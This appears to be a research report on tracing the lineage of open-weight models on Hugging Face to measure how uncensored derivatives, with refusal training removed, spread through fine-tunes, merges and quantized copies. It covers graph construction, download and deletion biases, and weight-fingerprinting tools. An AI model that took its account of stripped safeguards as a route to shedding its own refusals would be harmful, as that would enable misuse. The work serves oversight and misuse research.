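# Tracing model lineage on open hubs to measure and forecast the spread of uncensored AI models

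## What a model lineage graph records and why it is used to study misuse

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released such models. People mostly get them from a hub, a public site that hosts model files and descriptions; the largest is Hugging Face. People download a model, change it and upload the result, often noting which model they started from. Together, these notes form a family history of open models. Researchers use it, among other things, to follow the spread of versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

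Refusal training teaches a model to decline such requests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe a common method in which human evaluators rate the model's outputs and the developer trains the model on the ratings. A company that serves a closed model over the internet can also filter inputs and outputs and watch for abuse. A downloaded model lacks these further defences. People can run it on their own computers, even offline, and WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that the developers therefore cannot monitor what anyone asks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the safeguards of open-weight models are also much easier to remove, and a release is irreversible. A hub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

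An uncensored model is one whose refusal training someone has deliberately removed or weakened. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) distinguishes this permanent change to a model's weights from jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to trick an intact model. Researchers usually measure the change by the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A base model that never had refusal training may also answer most of these requests, even though nobody removed anything from it. Not all studies distinguish between these two kinds of model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "uncensored" to any model without proper safeguards, and its list includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads that never had safeguards.

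### One family, from release to laptop

Suppose a company releases a chat model called Alder, with 8 billion parameters and ordinary refusal training. At 16 bits per parameter, its file is 16 gigabytes. Any model made from Alder is called a derivative, and each entry on the hub is called a repository.

A hospital's software team trains Alder further on medical notes and uploads the result as Alder-Clinic. Alder-Clinic is a fine-tune, a derivative made by training its parent further. The team could instead have uploaded an adapter, a small separate file that stores only the change and that a user loads on top of Alder. A hobbyist makes a different fine-tune, Alder-Uncensored, which answers the harmful requests that Alder declined. The hobbyist's repository is the original, meaning the repository where this uncensored model first appears.

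A third person combines the parameters of Alder-Clinic and Alder-Uncensored into a merge, Alder-Blend. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) observe in *modelDNA* that all the mainstream merging methods approximate a weighted sum of the parents' parameters. For two parents, that is W = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂, with α₁ + α₂ = 1. It is hard to predict from the formula whether Alder-Blend will refuse any requests, so someone has to test it.

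Finally, another account quantizes Alder-Uncensored, storing its parameters at 4 bits instead of 16. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and it shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. These figures are realistic, since Bin Adil and Aamir worked with a 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model that took up 4.4 gigabytes, compared with roughly 15 for a full one. The new repository is a repackaged copy, and people who download it don't need special hardware or any knowledge of how the hobbyist removed the refusals.

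| Model | Parent | Relation to parent | Refuses harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | none | original release | yes |
| Alder-Clinic | Alder | fine-tune | probably, but untested |
| Alder-Uncensored | Alder | fine-tune | no |
| Alder-Blend | Alder-Clinic and Alder-Uncensored | merge | unknown |
| Alder-Uncensored-4bit | Alder-Uncensored | quantization | no |

The first three columns resemble what the hub records. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* describes a field where uploaders name the parent model, or several parents for a merge, and four labels for the relation: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. None of these labels indicates that refusals were removed. Alder-Clinic and Alder-Uncensored carry the same label, so an analyst has to fill in the last column by other means.

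### The graph and its shape

A lineage graph is a directed graph G = (V, E) in which each node in V is a model and each edge (u, v) in E runs from a parent u to a derivative v. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way. Each node records the model's weights, measured behaviour, licence and creation date, and each edge records the kind of change and the data used for it.

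Edges point forward in time, because a model must exist before anyone can make a derivative of it. A path along the edges can therefore never return to its start, which makes the graph acyclic. In a tree, each node can also have at most one parent. Alder-Blend has two parents, so the Alder family is a directed acyclic graph but not a tree.

This affects how descendants are counted. Alder has two descendants along the Clinic branch (Clinic and Blend) and three along the Uncensored branch (Uncensored, Blend and the 4-bit copy). Adding these gives five, but Blend is counted twice, so the correct total is four. In a large family with many merges, a program that treats the graph as a tree will either inflate the total or drop parents to avoid doing so. Dropping a parent is worse for studying misuse, because the lost link may be the one to the uncensored branch.

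Many real families still look like trees. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) find that merging, which gives a model more than one parent, is considerably rarer than the other kinds of derivation. One of their examples, the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 models over five generations. The base model had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41% of quantized models had no recorded derivatives. But Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, writes that "LLM lineages are not trees", since people also splice layers from different models and combine several fine-tunes into one larger model.

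A lineage graph has no edge for distillation, in which a developer trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Edges represent changes to weights, and the student inherits none of the teacher's weights, though it may gain many of the teacher's capabilities.

Researchers use lineage because there are too many models to test each one directly. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one model takes at least ten minutes, and they count about 700,000 language models on the hub in June 2024. One machine would need over thirteen years for the installations alone. A model's ancestry can help show whether it is uncensored without a direct test. One model in their study had no clear statement about its safeguards, but its record listed an uncensored parent and a training dataset full of harmful material. They inferred that the model was uncensored, and in their validation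 test its response success rate was 92.73%. Such an inference can be wrong, since later training might restore refusals as well as remove them. It also requires a recorded parent, and fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face list one, according to Horwitz and colleagues.

### How big the hub is, and what the numbers count

The 2025 census by Laufer and colleagues covered 1.86 million models. Bin Adil and Aamir give 2.9 million for July 2026, and Ritch found 3,265,679 on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. The last two totals imply a net gain of roughly 70,000 to 110,000 models a month. Horwitz and colleagues reported more than 100,000 a month in 2025, so there is no clear sign that monthly additions are speeding up, although the hub has grown by three quarters since the census. Analysts need these totals to tell whether uncensored models are growing faster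 than the hub as a whole.

All of these are counts of repositories, but people easily mistake them for counts of distinct models. If ten accounts repackage Alder-Uncensored, the hub gains ten repositories and no new uncensored model. A single repository can also hold the same model at several precisions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) states that its figures refer to repositories and not to unique sets of weights. It reports 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, so quoting the sum as the number of uncensored models overstates the variety on offer by a factor of more than three.

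A repository's download count is the number of requests the server receives for certain files, by default a small configuration file, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. A request for only the file's header counts as a download, even if no weights follow. For GGUF, a file format popular on home computers, every model file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository with six precisions adds six downloads. Hugging Face does not deduplicate the totals by user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. It offers the logs needed to count unique downloaders only to publishing organisations, as an extra on its Enterprise Plus plan. Outside researchers see two totals per repository, one for the last month and one for all time, and Sokhansanj notes that some uncensored repositories show neither.

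The number of people who use a model matters most for misuse, but downloads can overstate or understate it. The same person is counted again on every new computer or cloud machine, and Hugging Face (2026) says in its spring survey that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. But one download can serve thousands of people if somebody builds a chatbot on it, and copies passed along on a memory stick are never counted. Sokhansanj therefore treats downloads as a measure of distribution, not adoption. Hugging Face also reports that about half of its models have fewer than 200 total downloads each, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so the average per model is a poor guide to how often a typical model is downloaded.

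### Spreading a capability and losing a safeguard

Alder could already explain any chemistry and write any code that Alder-Uncensored can. Those capabilities became public when the company released Alder. The hobbyist removed the safeguards that restricted their use, and the account that made the 4-bit copy let people run the model on cheaper hardware. Sokhansanj's review of earlier experiments finds that removing safeguards did not substantially lower a model's performance on general tasks, so the uncensored copy is roughly as capable as its parent.

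A count of uncensored models is therefore a poor measure of danger. Every repository counts equally, but the fortieth uncensored version of Alder gives hardly anyone a new ability, while the first uncensored version of a much stronger successor might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses open-weight releases in terms of marginal risk, the extent to which a release raises the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same test works for derivatives. The hobbyist's upload saves only a little time for someone who could strip Alder's refusals unaided, but it gives someone without that skill answers that Alder would have refused. The report also cautions that small increases in marginal risk can add up, which applies to derivatives too.

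Stronger open-weight releases make more capable uncensored models possible. These could already come close to closed models in capability, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at less than a year.

The separation between safeguards and abilities is not complete. Lin and colleagues describe developers who fine-tune models on harmful material to make them better at producing it, and 10a Labs finds people merging uncensored models with others to gain abilities such as reasoning. In those cases a derivative can do things its parent did badly or not at all, so safeguards and abilities need separate tests.

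### The two questions and the steps towards an answer

The aim is to measure how fast people strip the safeguards from open-weight models and how fast the resulting models spread, and to find out whether anyone can forecast that spread well enough to act on it. The work follows the order below, and errors carry forward because a parent link missing at the start hides every model descended through it.

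1. Collect the hub's records on a stated date and build the graph from the parents that uploaders declare.
2. Compare weights to recover missing links and to catch false ones.
3. Decide which nodes are uncensored, from names, descriptions, ancestry or direct tests, and estimate how often the method is wrong.
4. Test a sample for compliance rate and for general ability, separately for each kind of modification.
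5. Count originals and repackaged copies over time, and measure the delay between a parent's release and its first uncensored derivative. Structural virality, the average distance between pairs of nodes in a diffusion tree, describes the shape of the spread: it is low when people copy one source directly and high when copies breed further copies.
6. Look outside the hub for evidence of use, for example in published applications.
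7. Fit a forecasting model. Some are growth curves for the total; others are network models, in which the branching ratio gives the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Below one, a cascade dies out unless new arrivals come from outside.
8. Run a backtest: fit the forecast to data up to a past date and compare it with what followed.
9. Judge whether the result is accurate enough to inform a decision about hosting or releasing a model.

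## Building the graph from hub records

Researchers once built graphs like this by hand. *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023) documented 128 models, 64 datasets, 70 applications and 356 dependencies between them. Hugging Face now holds more than three million models, so a program has to build the graph. This is fairly easy because the hub publishes a structured record for every repository.

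### Collecting the records

Laufer and colleagues collected their census in two stages. They first downloaded the model records from Hugging Face's API in successive batches of at most 1,000, which takes nearly 1,900 requests for 1.86 million models. Each record holds the repository's name, creation date, download count, number of likes, task and tags. They then fetched the model cards, the free-text descriptions that uploaders write, with a separate request for each model. The records take up about 500 megabytes without the cards and about 10 gigabytes with them, and both fit on a laptop.

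The links to a model's parents are in its tags. A tag that begins with `base_model:finetune:` ends with the name of the parent, and adapters, merges and quantizations have tags of the same form. The program turns each of these tags into an edge in the graph, labelled with the type of derivative. It also attaches the licence, which is in another tag, to the model's node, along with the date and the download count.

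IBM's Granite 3.1 family of 147 models shows how the search works. The program first looks for every record that lists the base model as its parent, and finds 18 of the 146 derivatives. It then looks for records that list any of those 18 as a parent, and repeats this until a round finds nothing new. The other 128 derivatives all descend from two of the 18, both fine-tunes. If the uploaders of those two had left the parent field blank, the search would have found 16 derivatives instead of 146.

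This generation-by-generation method is called breadth-first search, and it works in both directions. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) ran it forwards from each base model to count all its derivatives, and backwards from individual derivatives to list their ancestors. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the most derivatives, with 7,544. Researchers studying uncensored models need the forward search to find everything made from an uncensored model, and the backward search to check whether a given model has an uncensored ancestor.

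Rahman and colleagues also tried to fill in missing links with a program that read the hub's web pages listing each model's derivatives and searched the cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". Text searches like this can produce false links, for example when a card mentions another model only as a comparison. Looking for loops can catch some errors, since no model can be its own ancestor and a loop among models must therefore be a mistake in the data. Their graph, which also includes datasets, has 591 groups of nodes linked in loops. The largest group consists of 478 datasets, where a loop may just mean that the datasets overlap.

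To track changes in the hub over time, Rahman and colleagues saved the full list of repository names every day, compared it with the previous day's list, and collected records only for the names that had changed. They write the update as G(t+1) = G(t) ∪ Δ(t+1), where Δ(t+1) stands for the newly found dependencies. A union can only add to a graph, which suits a study of spread. The analyst should keep deleted models in the graph and note the day each one disappeared. The procedure also works outside Hugging Face. The same team used it on Kaggle, another hub, and obtained a graph with 2,640 models.

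### The shape of model families

Most fine-tunes are made directly from a model that is not itself a fine-tune. The census contains 191,072 fine-tuning links, and Laufer and colleagues also counted 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. They left merges out of this count, so each fine-tune has one parent and each chain ends in a different model. About 21% of fine-tunes therefore have a parent that is itself a fine-tune, and about 6% have a grandparent that is also a fine-tune.

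Language models have deeper families than computer-vision models. In a sample of over 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 96% of computer-vision models were one step from the root of their family, compared with 55% of language models. More than 5% of language models were at least five steps from the root. These figures show more depth than fine-tuning links alone, partly because they include merges and quantizations. People who remove refusals mostly work on language models, so the deeper families are the relevant ones here.

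To measure the shape of a family, Laufer and colleagues use structural virality, the average distance between pairs of nodes, which Goel and colleagues had earlier applied to online content. The distance d(i, j) is the number of edges on the path from i to j, ignoring their direction. For a tree with n nodes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

ν = [sum of d(i, j) over all pairs] ÷ [n(n − 1)/2].

Five models form ten pairs. If four of them are direct copies of the fifth, the tree is a star. The centre is one step from each copy, giving four pairs at distance 1, and the copies are two steps from each other, giving six pairs at distance 2. The distances sum to 4 + 12 = 16, and dividing by the ten pairs gives ν = 1.6. If each model after the first is instead a copy of the one before it, the tree is a chain, with four pairs at distance 1, three at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance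 4. The distances then sum to 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20, so ν = 2.0.

For larger trees, counting edge by edge is quicker. Cutting an edge splits a tree of n nodes into parts with s and n − s nodes, so that edge lies on the path between s(n − s) pairs. Summing s(n − s) over all the edges gives the total distance. In the five-node star, each of the four edges cuts off one node, so the total is 4 × (1 × 4) = 16, as before.

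The small difference between 1.6 and 2.0 grows with the size of the family. A star scores 2 − 2/n, which never reaches 2, while a chain scores (n + 1)/3. With 147 models, as in the Granite family, a star would score 1.99 and a chain 49.3. The actual Granite family must score at least 2.2, which it would score if all 128 later models were direct children of the two fertile fine-tunes, split as unevenly as possible. Any further depth would raise the score. But no two models in a family of five generations can be more than ten steps apart, so the score is far below a chain's.

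Across the census, structural virality was quite low in many families, which fits a pattern of direct copying from one source, but a number of models sat at the end of chains nearly 40 generations long. The examples in Rahman and colleagues suggest that such chains can be one uploader's successive versions rather than the work of 40 different people. Their longest chain has 39 levels and leads to a model called command-r-1-layer, and every ancestor in it except the base is a fine-tune. Several of the next longest lead to models with names like clinical_259k, clinical_260k and clinical_300k, which look like successive saves from one training project. Horwitz and colleagues call this pattern a "snake" and note that it often arises when someone uploads a sequence of versions from a single training run. For a study of how uncensored models pass between people, it would make sense to treat consecutive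 models from the same account as one node before computing structural virality, because one person's uploads can otherwise look like a long chain of transmission.

Structural virality also requires a tree, so Laufer and colleagues kept only the first-listed parent of each merge. This matters little for a general description of the hub, but a search for uncensored ancestors should use every listed parent.

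The census also shows that the ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, starting slowly, then rising steeply and levelling off, as many other innovations do. These families are a biased sample, since a family has to take off to be among the ten largest. The curves also describe past growth, and forecasting the rest of a curve from its first half is much harder.

### What derivatives inherit

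Laufer and colleagues use the language of genetics to describe how closely models resemble their relatives. They turned each model's record into a list of weighted terms, giving more weight to terms that are rare across the hub. They measured the similarity of two lists on a scale from 0, for no shared terms, to 1, for the same mix. Because the census contains nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tuned siblings, they drew samples. As expected, relatives resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

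Random changes would produce the opposite result, because a child differs from its parent by one set of changes and from a sibling by two. Siblings can only be more alike if people tend to change the same things in the same direction. Three measures of similarity, applied to both records and cards, showed the same general pattern. However, they compared the models' descriptions, not their weights or behaviour. Two people who use the same fine-tuning software may get many of the same tags automatically, even if one trains a medical assistant and the other removes a model's refusals.

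Licences clearly tend to change in one direction. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, 14.98%, or about 48,000, had different licences. For each pair of the 20 most common licences, the authors checked which way models more often switched, then looked for the ranking that best fit these directions. The best ranking matched 132 of the 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. Restrictive and commercial licences were mostly near the top, and looser ones near the bottom. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people who pass on a derivative to include the agreement, and forbids certain uses. Gemma derivatives under a different licence most often carried Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules.

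The authors suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Some of the changes could also be due to carelessness, because an uploader may keep a template's default licence. Either way, the licence shown on a derivative does not reliably show which terms apply to it, so an analyst should also check the licences of its ancestors.

Documentation gets thinner with each generation. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". This makes text searches less useful in later generations, since a card generated from a template is less likely to mention that somebody removed the model's refusals.

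### Comparing the maps

Four studies from 2025 mapped Hugging Face in different ways, and their totals are not interchangeable. In the fourth, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had access to the hub's internal download logs.

| Study | Models on the hub at the time | What the graph or dataset covers | Source of parent links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horwitz and colleagues | over 1.5 million | a map of about 63,000 models, plus statistics on over 400,000 links | declared parents |
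| Rahman and colleagues | 1.8 million | 334,020 models and 68,634 datasets | interface, web listings and card text |
| Laufer and colleagues | 1.86 million | all models, with 191,072 fine-tuning links | tags |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.88 million | 2,875 heavily downloaded models | human annotators |

Horwitz and colleagues use their map, the Model Atlas, to show that a model's position in the graph helps predict its properties. Only 300 of the 17,500 models they took from the Mistral-7B family had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. They estimated a model's score by averaging those of its five nearest neighbours in the graph. The estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the graph. They also guessed missing licences from the most common licence among sibling models and were right 85% of the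 time, compared with 49% when they used the most common licence overall.

Guessing in the same way whether a model refuses harmful requests could work for quantizations, which barely change the weights. It is riskier for fine-tunes, because a single round of training can remove refusals that a model's siblings still have.

In the atlas, half of the models that have any derivatives have fewer downloads than their derivatives combined. Horwitz and colleagues therefore propose adding up the downloads of a model and all its descendants. For an uncensored original with many repackaged copies, this total would be a much better measure of distribution than the original's own count. The total still counts downloads, not people, and it must include each merge only once.

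Rahman et al. and Laufer et al. collected their data at nearly the same time, but Rahman et al. report 115,211 fine-tuned models and Laufer et al. report 191,072 fine-tuning links. Growth of the hub cannot explain the gap, because their totals of 1.8 and 1.86 million models differ by only about 3%. Neither paper explains it, but the Rahman et al. dataset seems to contain errors. Several entries in its list of most-used datasets have the names of models, such as TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0 and Starling-LM-7B-alpha. Some counts in that list are exactly 300, which suggests that the program stopped reading after a fixed number of entries. The tag-based census by Laufer et al. looks like the safer source for counting fine-tunes.

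Longpre and colleagues traded breadth for accuracy by studying only the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks, a total of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey gives the same percentage for the "top 200" models, but probably means all 2,875. Four trained annotators read the cards, papers and code to determine whether each model inherited its weights from another. Using the same architecture did not count. According to the revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an expert rechecked about a tenth of the labels and found at least 90% of them correct in every category.

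Their results are weighted by downloads, so they describe what people download rather than what they upload. Quantizations make up 29% of the models in the graph by Rahman and colleagues, but in the annotated sample they accounted for practically no downloads up to 2022 and 12.2% in 2025. About 7% of downloads went to models at least two derivations away from a base model. The sample is of limited use for studying uncensored models because few of them are likely to be among the hub's 200 most popular models in any week. Annotators could use a similar approach to check the tags, though, by tracing the parents of a few hundred uncensored models by hand.

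Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to the developer of the original base model. To find that model, they follow the parent links upwards until they reach a model with no known parent. If a model has several parents, they follow the first one listed. If a parent is no longer public, the credit stays with the downloaded model, so deleting one intermediate model can disconnect all its descendants from the original base model.

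### Missing parents and missing cards

Fewer than 30% of models have a parent listed in their hub record. Some of the others have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, while the rest have one that the uploader didn't mention. The record looks the same in both cases, but comparing the models' weights can help to tell them apart.

Rahman and colleagues report a far lower figure, with only 50,156 models, or 2.79%, providing a "model tree". This cannot be the share of models with a known parent, because their own graph contains 305,636 derivatives, about 17% of the hub, and the census found almost four times as many fine-tuning links from tags alone. They do not define "model tree", so the figure is best left out of comparisons.

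Published figures for missing model cards range from a third to over 60%. Much of the difference comes from the date and from what each study counts as undocumented:

- Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of 1.86 million models in mid-2025, so 33% had none.
- Rahman and colleagues counted about 550,000 models with no metadata beyond a name on 30 June 2025, or 31% of 1.8 million. They counted nearly 400,000 more as empty, and the two groups together make up about 53%.
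- Horwitz and colleagues give two figures for a hub of about 1.5 million models: over 50% in one passage and over 60% in others. They cite three earlier papers for the higher figure, so it may describe an older and smaller hub.

The figures of 33% and 31% agree well, and counting empty repositories as undocumented brings the 31% close to the atlas's "over 50%". Whether empty repositories are counted is a plausible explanation for the difference, but it is unproven because the studies define their categories differently. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation* (2026) covers a different population of 760,460 models, so comparing its percentages would require the same care.

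Models inside family trees almost always have a card, so none of these figures applies to them. They have one partly because uploaders declare a model's parent in the card's metadata, and a model without a card usually can't appear in the graph as another model's child. The lineage graph therefore describes the better documented part of the hub, and we can learn little from it about people who upload a file and write nothing.

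### Dates, deletions and downloads

Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that same date, so a growth curve for an old family starts with a false jump. This has little effect on studies of uncensored models, because nearly all the open chat models whose refusals people remove came later, but it distorts long-term comparisons with the hub as a whole. Creation times after that date are fairly reliable. Horwitz and colleagues checked over 400,000 recorded links and found that the parent was older than the child in 99.73% of them. The remaining 0.27% are worth checking by hand because some may have the wrong parent tag.

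Deletions cause more trouble. Between 25 June and 15 July 2025, Rahman and colleagues recorded about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day, or roughly one deletion for every five additions. They mention licensing problems, privacy concerns and the replacement of outdated models as common reasons. Their method compares lists of names, so a renamed repository probably counts as one deletion and one addition. A model uploaded and removed between two daily snapshots doesn't appear at all.

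A single snapshot of a hub leaves out deleted models, so a history reconstructed from it undercounts earlier uploads. Suppose people upload 100 uncensored models every month, and 5% of those still online disappear each month. A snapshot taken at the end of the twelfth month, before any of that month's uploads have disappeared, shows 100 models from month twelve, 95 from month eleven and 57 from month one. Monthly uploads seem to have grown by 75% over the year, although they stayed constant. If uncensored models disappear faster than ordinary ones, because the hub removes them or their uploaders change their minds, the false growth is larger and a comparison with the rest of the hub is also wrong.

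A deleted model can be detected if it has children, because their records still list it as their parent. Horwitz and colleagues used these references to find that 1,612 of 33,870 source models (4.8%) were gone. One of them, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, had left 3,038 broken references. The researchers restored the missing node by hand and reconnected its children. But no other record refers to a deleted model without children, and most derivatives have no children. The share of missing source models is therefore a poor guide to how many derivatives have vanished, and measuring that requires repeated snapshots.

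The rest of the record has a similar weakness. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* warns that licences, access restrictions and cards are visible only in their current form. If an uploader deletes the word "uncensored" from a card, a later snapshot will not show that it was ever there. The census also identifies licence changes by comparing current labels, but some parent models may have had a different licence when people copied them.

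Download counts also have to be recorded regularly, because the hub's public totals include no weekly history. Subtracting one saved all-time total from a later one gives the downloads in between, but it can't recover the weekly history before the first snapshot. Longpre and colleagues have released weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025, which fill part of this gap. These figures are cleaner than the public totals because they count at most one download per user, model and day. However, they leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads and models that were no longer public when the team collected the data. A study of uncensored models would therefore miss many small repositories and any popular ones the hub had already taken down.

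## Recovering missing or false parent links from the weights

Most models on Hugging Face have no listed parent, and the parents that uploaders do list can be wrong. The weights are a second source of evidence, because a derivative's weights are usually close to the corresponding weights in its parent.

### Why a derivative resembles its parent

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. A model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, while a fine-tune starts from its parent's finished weights and usually stays close to them. Ritch compared Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model from Alibaba, with its base model and found that a typical weight matrix had changed by 9.4%. Eight other fine-tunes of the same base had changed by only about 0.09%.

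The simplest way to test whether two models are related is to treat their weights as lists of numbers, a and b, and compute the cosine, a·b ÷ (|a||b|). The cosine is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For n weights, chance alone typically produces a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.0014 for half a million weights, so a cosine of 0.9 can't be a coincidence.

A model's parentage remains detectable in its weights even after very long further training. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* that rotating a model's internal coordinates, and adjusting every layer to match, changes neither its outputs nor the error that training tries to reduce. Training therefore doesn't push a model toward such a rotation, so a derivative keeps its parent's orientation. Models that start from different random numbers have unrelated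 orientations, even if they learn from the same data. The argument isn't exact for AdamW, a very common training algorithm, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong matches between parents and derivatives after trillions of tokens (word fragments) of further training with it.

Their test uses the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens. They take the tokens that both models share and compute the rotation U that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. For a parent and child, U is usually close to the identity matrix or a reordering of it. If P is the closest reordering, d the length of an embedding and t = Tr(PUᵀ) the agreement between the two, the probability of such a match by chance is roughly

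p = d! × exp(−t²/2).

Perfect agreement gives t = d. For d = 4,096, p falls below 0.05 when t reaches about 245, or 6% of the maximum, so even a weak alignment can be statistically significant.

### Fingerprinting a model with modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their program, modelDNA, to run on a laptop. A model file in the common safetensors format begins with a header that lists where each matrix is stored, and programs can request any part of a file from the hub. So modelDNA needs about two minutes to read 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of reading the full file of about 15 gigabytes.

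From each large matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, about 524,000 in total. The matrix's role, layer and size determine the positions of the blocks, so the program reads the same positions in every model of the same shape. It then computes four kinds of fingerprint:

- the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, which forms a curve from the first layer to the last
- the small vectors that rescale or shift signals inside the model
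- the sampled weights themselves, for comparison by cosine
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't change under rotation

A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

The program compares each new fingerprint with those of 37 foundation models. A logistic formula, fitted to artificial model families, combines the four similarities into a probability. If a similarity is unavailable, the formula uses the average for unrelated pairs, which makes the program less likely to name a parent. A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match, and one from 0.50 up to 0.90 counts as unresolved. Bin Adil and Aamir chose a high threshold because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent.

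They tested the program on real models whose developers had documented the parent. It ranked the true parent first in all 13 scored cases, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The weakest true match scored 0.943 and the strongest false one 0.660. The paper describes the unresolved band as empty, but 0.660 lies inside it. The samples are also small. A program with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 107 independent pairs, and one that misses a fifth of true parents would have about the same chance of finding all 13. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *SeedPrints* that tests on fine-tuned models are considerably easier than other lineage tests and may give "a false sense of safety".

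modelDNA could not confirm the parents of two other models. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't align models of different depths. For a copy in GPTQ, a quantized format it can't unpack, it ranked the true parent first but gave no firm verdict.

The program reads GGUF files without this problem. But at 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The program can link Alder-Uncensored-4bit to the Alder family, yet it would give much the same result for a 4-bit copy of the original Alder, which still refuses harmful requests.

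### Recovering the recipe of a merge

The weighted-sum formula for a merge such as Alder-Blend also holds for modelDNA's samples, because the program reads the same positions in the merge and its parents. If y is the merge's sample and the xᵢ are those of the candidate parents, then

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1.

Ordinary least squares, which chooses the αᵢ that minimise the squared error, works badly without the constraint. Fine-tunes of the same base have cosines of 0.99 or more with each other, so very different mixtures fit almost equally well. The constraint makes it possible to subtract the shared base x₀ from every term:

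y − x₀ ≈ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − x₀).

Only the changes made by each fine-tune remain, and these are nearly unrelated when they come from separate training runs.

Suppose two sampled weights are (1.000, 2.000) in Alder, (1.020, 2.000) in Alder-Clinic, (1.000, 2.030) in Alder-Uncensored and (1.012, 2.012) in Alder-Blend. Relative to Alder, Clinic changed them by (0.020, 0), Uncensored by (0, 0.030) and Blend by (0.012, 0.012). Only Clinic changed the first weight, so its share of Blend is 0.012/0.020 = 0.6. Only Uncensored changed the second, so its share is 0.012/0.030 = 0.4. These shares add up to 1, which leaves no share for Alder itself. Two unknown shares can nearly always fit two weights exactly, but modelDNA fits about half a million weights at once, so a good fit there is evidence that the proposed parents are correct.

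Monarch-7B is a merge of three parents, in proportions its developer published as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The program recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In another merge, the proportions varied by layer, and the recovered curve for the attention matrices correlated at 0.999 with the published one.

It is harder to establish that a model is a merge at all. The program measures the share of the best single parent's error that disappears when it allows a mixture. This share is close to 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. An ordinary sibling still scores about 0.25, because adding any second relative improves the fit slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold at 0.30. Monarch-7B scored 0.219, so the program did not certify it as a merge, although it did recover the model's recipe.

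The fit also depends on the list of candidates. For AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B, the program assigned a weight of 1.000 to Monarch-7B and about zero to two decoys. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the program spread the weight among them and assigned 0.44 to a grandparent. Someone has to suspect the right parents before running the fit, and an ordinary scan doesn't flag merges within a single family.

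### Comparing models of different shapes

Spanner, Ritch's method, can compare models that differ in size, vocabulary and number of layers. It describes each layer by how that layer relates tokens to one another, using only the tokens that all the models share. A model's layers then span a subspace, and the distance D between two models is the angle between their subspaces. D is 0 for models that differ only by a rotation or a duplicated layer, and close to π/2 ≈ 1.571 for unrelated models. Removing 4 of a model's 28 layers should give D = arccos √(24/28) = 0.388, which is what Ritch measured.

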